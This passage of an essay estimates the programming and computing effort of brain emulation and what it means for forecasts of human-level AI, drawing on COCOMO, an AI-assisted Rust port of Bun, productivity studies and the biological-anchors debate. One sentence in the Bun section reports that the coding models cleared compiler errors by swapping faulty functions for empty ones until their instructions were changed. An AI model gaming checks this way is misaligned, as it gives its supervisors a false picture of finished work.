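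### How wrong software estimates usually are

One possible explanation for the differences is that people are bad at estimating software projects. *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) reports surveys covering 8,000 projects in 350 organisations. In 2006, 35 percent of projects met their budget and schedule, 46 percent overran and 19 percent were cancelled.

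COCOMO II's errors are much smaller than the spread of the brain estimates. It came within 30 percent of the actual effort for three-quarters of the 161 projects, and for 80 percent of them once users adjusted it to local conditions. Judgments of difficulty can cause larger errors. Boehm and Valerdi describe an older database of 169 programs in which a fairly complex project, at the 80th percentile, needed about seven person-months per thousand instructions. Rating the same project at the 60th percentile would roughly halve the estimate.

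If two people estimated the same brain program and each was wrong by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, their answers would differ by a factor of 100. A factor of 180 million would take more than eight tenfold errors, all in the same direction.

The 30 percent figure makes the formula look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. It comes from the same projects that supplied the constants, and those projects were finished, so their sizes were known. Boehm and Valerdi say that estimating the number of lines accurately early in a project is a major challenge. They also mention that estimating methods based on neural networks were accurate to within 10 percent on some projects but often much less accurate on projects outside their training data. Every estimate for a brain has both problems, because nobody knows how large the program would be or has finished a similar project.

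### Writing a program and finding out what to write

COCOMO estimates cover only the work done after requirements analysis, the stage at which a team works out what the software has to do. For a payroll system, this stage involves talking to accountants and reading tax rules. A team emulating a brain would have to discover how the neurons behave and how their connections change, which is most of the scientific problem.

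The formula has a rating for novelty, but it hardly affects the estimate. Changing a million-line project from "somewhat unprecedented" to "thoroughly unprecedented" adds 19 percent, or about 90 person-years. The rating was meant to reflect the trouble an engineering team has with an unfamiliar product, not decades of research in another science.

The COCOMO estimate for the 973-line program that runs Llama 2 is about three months of work for one person. That is reasonable for a programmer who can look up the network's design, but it leaves out the decades of research that produced the design.

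COCOMO can account for wasted work if someone can estimate how much there will be. It treats a project that discards 20 lines for every 100 it keeps as 20 percent larger. If a team had to write and abandon nine complete brain programs before the tenth worked, the effort for a million-line program would rise from 490 to about 6,100 person-years. But nobody has a sound basis for choosing nine rather than two or two hundred, and each failure might require new experiments as well as new code.

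### A half-million-line program ported in 11 days

AI systems that write code provide a practical test because they greatly reduce one part of the effort. In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to rewrite Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust while keeping its behavior the same. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the job covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

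Sumner first spent about three hours working with the model to decide how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, the new language, and tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of the model then translated the remaining files in parallel. For each batch of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. None of the translated code worked at first. The copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then every failing test, until all the tests passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. Using the model cost about $165,000 at list prices.

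| Method, for 535,496 lines | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Writing them from scratch, by COCOMO II | 245 |
| Automatic translation, at the manual's rate of 2,400 statements per person-month | 19 |
| Porting by hand, by Sumner's guess | 3 |
| The port with AI | 0.03, plus $165,000 |

If Sumner's guess is right, AI reduced the human time about a hundredfold. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source, but his main claims can be partly checked. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched the released version of Anthropic's Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. The 11 days don't include the time spent fixing the new version's 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) or the 11 rounds of security review after the merge.

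At the same speed and price per line, a million lines would take three weeks and cost about $310,000, while one line per synapse would still take 10 million person-years and cost $55 trillion. Faster programming reduces both estimates in the same proportion, so their ratio remains 180 million.

### Smaller gains in ordinary development

Most programming is not porting, and AI has increased output much less in this other work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose management had set a target of doubling output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for others to check and add to the product. Ten months after management announced the target, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09.

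Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To account for this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools and adjusted for company-wide changes. Their more cautious estimate is a factor of 1.46, but it is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. In code repositories created before 2022, the increase was only 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

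Each code reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many kinds of defect.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, comparing those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all types of tool combined, adopters produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but only 1.3 times as many finished releases. Total use of new apps did not increase in the four app marketplaces they examined.

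They explain the pattern by the stages that still depend on people, such as review and deciding what to release. More code is a poor substitute for this work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25, a low value. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

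If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Raising code to 17.3 increases output to about 1.26, and adding more code cannot raise it further. Different weights would change this limit, but output would still have a limit as long as human work stayed the same.

Both studies measured commercial and open-source software, not neuroscience. In a brain project, the slow stages would include experiments on living animals as well as review. If the research took 30,000 person-years, as in the earlier illustration, producing a million lines of code without human effort would reduce the total work by only 1.6 percent. AI could save far more by speeding up the research itself, but the number of lines it writes doesn't show how much.

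### Why a brain is harder than a port

Bun already worked, so the old program defined what the new one had to do. A model could find out what a function should return by reading or running the original. Sumner also had a test suite that did not depend on the programming language. The suite made 1,386,826 checks on one operating system, and each failed test came with a record of where in the code it failed.

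Brain modellers can observe a living brain, but they have no written version of its rules to read, and each new check may need its own experiment. Shiu and colleagues had 164 predictions to compare with the behaviour of real flies, while Bun's suite has more than 8,000 times as many checks. When a prediction failed, they could not tell from the result whether the fault lay in the wiring, the neuron rule or chemistry missing from the model.

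The port also had problems that would be much harder to notice in a brain emulation. At one stage the models removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and Sumner had to change their instructions. Most of the 19 regressions came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently, and more than a million checks did not catch them. A brain emulation could similarly have the correct wiring but the wrong rule for what a synapse does, and there would be far fewer tests to reveal the error.

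Some of the software for an emulation does resemble a port. For example, a team might move an established neuron model to faster hardware and use the old version to get the correct answer for any input. Current AI systems should be well suited to that job. They could also write many candidate rules for a neuron whose behaviour nobody understands, but choosing between them would require measurements from a real neuron.

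## What the estimates imply for forecasts of human-level AI

If human-level AI needs a program like the brain's, the effort needed to write that program helps predict when such AI will arrive. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves reasoned this way in an October 2011 essay for Technology Review. They disagreed with Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" around 2045, when machines smarter than people would make the future impossible to predict. Allen and Greaves thought the software would take much longer. Kurzweil replied there later that month, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long extracts from both sides.

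### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves did not count lines of code or person-years. Their argument is about the research that has to come first. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks it into steps, which in shortened form are:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
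3. They will not understand the brain well enough by 2045, because they have barely begun and science does not speed up steadily.
4. They will not be able to duplicate a brain by then either, because a scan is no use without knowing how the parts behave.
5. AI research is also too far from the goal, and too slow, to create an equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves based the third step on what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes the passage in which they apply this to the brain, contrasting a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain's circuits, each of which evolution and the environment have refined individually. Kling, an economist, thinks the same brake slows research on cancer and the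 economy. One of his readers objected that the world had also seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it.

How much the brake matters depends on its strength. Suppose researchers start with 1,000 questions about the brain and answer 50 a year, and each answer raises b new questions on average. The number they have to answer in total is

1,000 × (1 + b + b² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − b)

If answers raise no new questions, researchers finish in 20 years. If each answer raises an average of 0.5 new questions, they need 40 years, and if the average is 0.9, they need 200. If it is one or more, they never finish. Nobody has measured this average, so the brake alone cannot rule out 2045. AI Impacts similarly criticizes the essay for offering too little support for its claims about speed. Judging those claims would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI.

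The evidence since 2011 is mixed. Allen founded an institute for brain research, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes rapid progress in collecting data. Connectomes have become much cheaper, and researchers have mapped part of the mouse visual cortex, which many had thought impossible. But the worm's wiring diagram has still not led to a complete model, which supports the fourth step of the argument.

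*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) disputed that step. Cannon argued that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it, and that scanners would eventually capture the brain's activity as well as its structure. His example was functional MRI, which is far too coarse for an emulation because it measures blood flow in regions containing many thousands of neurons.

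### Hundreds of trillions of bytes

Kurzweil replied that it was "simply impossible" for every structure and circuit in the brain to be unique. If they were, the design would need a few bytes for each of the 100 trillion connections he counted, or hundreds of trillions of bytes in total. The human genome holds 764 million bytes, so a design of 200 trillion bytes would be about 260,000 times too large for it. Kurzweil put the real design at tens of millions of bytes. If it is 25 million, each byte has to account for four million connections, which is possible only if the brain repeats its patterns a great many times.

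This is a good argument against the literal claim that evolution designed each circuit separately. But Allen and Greaves had written that evolution and the environment shaped the circuits together, and the genome does not limit what the environment adds. Kurzweil agreed that learning adds a significant amount of information but replied that AI systems can learn too.

A small design could also take a lot of research to work out, so Kurzweil could be right about the number of bytes and Allen and Greaves right about the slow pace of brain science. The blogger who reprinted the exchange added that the cerebellum, one of Kurzweil's examples of repetition, is a poor guide to the complexity of the rest of the brain.

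Kurzweil also defended his use of trends by writing that technology is like a gas, whose overall behaviour is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison suits the price of computing, which people have measured for decades, but it is harder to apply to knowledge of the brain, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

### Software that nobody designed

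Allen and Greaves's argument for a late date depends on a premise they stated but did not defend, that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of reading notes). They considered AI built from scratch, but expected the complexity brake to slow that too. They assumed that someone would have to know how the program thinks before anyone could build it.

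Training avoids this requirement. Programmers write a network whose parameters start at random values, along with a measure of how wrong its answers are. The computer gives the network an example, measures the error and works out how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger. It then adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error:

new value = old value − step size × (change in error ÷ change in parameter)

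The computer repeats this for an enormous number of examples. The programmers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but not the final values, and they usually cannot explain what a particular value is for. Carlsmith describes training as turning computation and data "into software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". Turing hoped for something similar from his child machine.

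Training replaces programming work with a great deal of computing. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself during training, and no programmer had to write down what it learned from them.

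The networks are also not copies of the brain. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Kurzweil noted in 2011 that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, though he hoped brain research would speed up that progress.

Allen and Greaves may therefore have been right that understanding the brain takes a long time but wrong about when AI will arrive. Their argument would be strong again if trained systems stopped improving before they reached human level and the missing abilities turned out to require knowledge of how the brain works. So far, trained systems have kept improving without such knowledge.

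### The brain as a guide to computing power

If training supplies the software, a forecaster needs to know how much computing it takes. The brain is one basis for an estimate, since it does human intellectual work with a limited amount of tissue. In the 1980s, Moravec used the brain to estimate that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

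Carlsmith's 2020 study, for which he consulted more than 30 experts, is a more careful attempt. He used four methods:

- adding up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to perform its tasks
- finding a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scaling up to the whole
- using the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit
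- using the amount of communication within the brain as evidence, a method he discussed only briefly

Carlsmith gave the most weight to the first method, with a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If 10¹⁴ synapses each handle one signal a second, and each signal takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of that range. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be necessary. The 10¹⁵ figure is ten thousand times lower than the 10¹⁹ that Schons estimates for a model of the human brain. A system that only has to match the brain's performance can leave out details that an emulation must keep.

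In 2020, a processor with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost around $10,000, so ten of them would have supplied Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000. Even one was ten times as fast as Moravec thought necessary, yet nobody had human-level AI. Carlsmith warned against treating his estimates as a forecast of when it will arrive. He assumed ample memory, fast communication and the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. Memory was an obstacle for Izhikevich, who ran a brain simulation whose synapses would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step.

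### A genome's worth of parameters

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, used his work to estimate the computing needed to train a powerful AI system, not just to run one. Her 2020 report combined several "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate how much training is necessary. One was the computation a person's brain performs from birth to adulthood, and another was the computation performed over the whole of evolution. Three more started from a neural network with about the brain's processing power.

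Cotra's genome anchor starts from the number of bytes in the genome, as Kurzweil's estimate does, but converts them into parameters, which are numbers for a computer to find, instead of lines of code for people to write. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, the model in this anchor has the processing power of a human brain and as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

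The amount of training then depends on what Cotra called the horizon length, which is how long it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked immediately, but a change to an animal's genome may take years to prove useful because the animal has to grow up and reproduce. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, points out that the genome anchor assumes training that resembles evolution, so it makes sense only with long horizons. The anchor also assumes that training searches much more efficiently than evolution did.

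A rough version of the calculation is

training computation = FLOP/s of the model × seconds per test × number of tests

Suppose that the model runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that each test takes about three years (10⁸ seconds) and that training needs one test for each of 764 million parameters:

10¹⁵ × 10⁸ × 7.64 × 10⁸ ≈ 7.6 × 10³¹ operations

Cotra's own median for the genome anchor was about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, about 40 times higher than the total from the simpler figures. With the simpler figures, a computer running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need about 240,000 years to finish the computation. If each test took one second instead of three years, it would finish in 21 hours.

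The number of parameters is easy to reach, since the smallest Llama 2 model has about nine times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The estimated computation is large because of the three-year tests, and the right length for a test can't be inferred from the size of the genome. Counting only the functional DNA, about a ninth of the total, would reduce the computation by a factor of nine, while shortening the tests could reduce it by a factor of 100 million.

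Cotra gave most of her weight to the neural network anchors, so the genome had a limited effect on her forecast. *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her forecast as a 10 percent chance of "transformative" AI by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is not quite the same as human-level AI.

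### The dispute over biological anchors

Twenty years after counting the modules of the cortex, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the use of biological estimates to forecast human-level AI. He called it "the trick that never works" in the subtitle of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. A brain and an AI program use power in different ways, so knowing how much one uses is little help in estimating how much the other needs. He thought the same was true of computation, because a new method could need far less of it than the brain does, and nobody can tell from biology when someone will invent that method.

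Yudkowsky thought people could predict that AI would arrive eventually but not when, though he expected it sooner than Cotra did.

Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, defended the focus on computing power in a comment on the essay. Progress in AI depends on computing power, research labour and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude over the field's history and labour by only a few, so Shulman thought it reasonable for a forecast to give computing power the most attention. He added that many software improvements had depended on better hardware.

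Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, replied that methods can improve even when the amount of research labour stays steady. She asked whether a chatbot in the style of the 1960s program Eliza could compete with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware. If it could not, then more computing power could not have replaced the new ideas behind GPT-3.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used chess programs to compare the effects of better methods and better hardware. With modern methods, a programmer could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the computing budget. With modern hardware, the same win would have cost less than a thousandth as much. Which contributed more depends on the level of play the forecaster chooses as the target. Hardware contributed more to reaching the 1995 level, but methods matter more for reaching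 the 2015 level, because the old programs gain so little from faster computers.

Kosoy also suggested that the anchors might work as upper limits. AI should match the brain by the time it has the same computing power, or sooner if evolution did not find the best method available. The argument assumes that researchers find good methods soon after they have the hardware to use them. It also leaves open whether to count the computation in one lifetime or in all of evolution, and the two give very different dates.

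Neither side has been fully right so far. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, credits Cotra with foreseeing the importance of scale and the current AI boom. It finds that most of the assumptions her contemporaries challenged have held up, but that her central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky was right that the date would be too late, and Shulman was right that computing power deserved close attention.

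### Which is likely to come first

According to Astral Codex Ten, most current forecasts for human-level AI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect present methods to fail. Definitions vary, and a forecaster who requires AI to do every kind of intellectual work will give a later date than one who requires only most of it.

Forecasts for brain emulation are later than those for human-level AI. Schons suggests that a generic human model could arrive in the late 2040s but thinks it could take decades longer. Sandberg's model gives a median arrival date of 2064.

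It is possible to calculate how much emulation adds to a forecast. If emulation and AI of other kinds are independent, the chance of having at least one of them by a given date is

1 − (1 − chance of other AI) × (1 − chance of emulation)

The table uses Sandberg's figures for emulation. The chances of other AI are only examples.

| By | Chance of other AI | Chance of emulation | Chance of either |
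|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 50% | 2.4% | 51% |
| 2064 | 80% | 40% | 88% |
| 2064 | 10% | 40% | 46% |

Emulation hardly changes the 2040 forecast of someone who expects AI fairly soon. It matters most to someone who doubts that present methods will succeed, because most of the remaining chance then comes from emulation. Allen and Greaves would have doubted both routes, since they thought neither could succeed until brain science advanced. A skeptic who agrees with them should use a figure below 40 percent in the last row.

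The first emulation might also have little practical effect. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, the 20,000 processors in Schons's estimate would cost $40,000 an hour, 200 times the pay of a person who earns $200 an hour. To count as human-level AI, the emulation would also have to learn. A model whose synapses never change might respond sensibly for a few minutes, but it could not remember the morning's work in the afternoon.

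### How AI could speed up emulation

The assumption of independence is weakest when AI arrives first, because AI could then do much of the work needed to develop emulation. A human-level system could design experiments, write simulators and search for the rules that neurons follow, and many copies could work at once.

In one run worked by hand from Sandberg's model, the computer is affordable by 2030, the scan is ready in 2040, and the neuroscience needed for emulation is finished in 2051. If human-level AI arrived in 2035 and made the remaining 16 years of neuroscience go ten times as fast, the neuroscience would be finished by 2037. Emulation would then arrive in 2040, when the scan is ready, which is 11 years earlier than in the original run and five years after the AI.

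AI cannot shorten the physical work as easily as the software work. At LICONN's speed, scanning a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years. If better optics made each microscope fifty times as fast, finishing in one year would take about 18,000 microscopes, which would cost $3.1 to $4.4 billion at $175,000 to $250,000 each. People or robots would have to build the microscopes, and cut, expand and stain the tissue. Researchers would probably also want to emulate a mouse first, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back for a measurement they had missed.

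These delays could be short compared with the decades in earlier forecasts. But in this case the date of emulation depends on the date of AI, so using the emulation date to predict when AI will arrive would be circular.

### When an estimate should change a forecast

Human-level AI will arrive when the fastest method succeeds:

arrival = earliest of (emulation, training, any other method)

A high estimate of the effort needed to emulate the brain should change a forecast of human-level AI only to the extent that the forecaster was relying on emulation. Suppose someone proved that an emulation needed a separate line of code for every synapse, and therefore at least 60 billion person-years of programming. Emulation would be hopeless, but language models would be no harder to train.

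A low estimate can support an earlier forecast if it covers all the work. Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code leaves out the research. It should still change the mind of someone who thought AI was centuries away because the brain's innate design would take trillions of lines to write, but it gives no reason to expect AI in any particular decade. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary, and the same is true of programming effort.

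An estimate of innate design could matter more if trained systems kept failing at something that infants do easily. Researchers might then suspect that evolution had built in an ability that training was not producing. The size of the genome would limit how much design could be missing, but researchers would still have to identify which part mattered and work out how to test it. The time each test took could matter far more than the number of bytes.

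Results from animals would be better evidence about emulation than another count of synapses or genes. Suppose a few researchers used a mouse's connectome and a small set of rules for all its neurons to build a model that learned a maze as that mouse had. The time that Sandberg's model allows for neuroscience should then fall sharply. A forecaster who expects human-level AI by 2035 would have little reason to change that date, but one who expects present methods to fail should forecast human-level AI years earlier than before.
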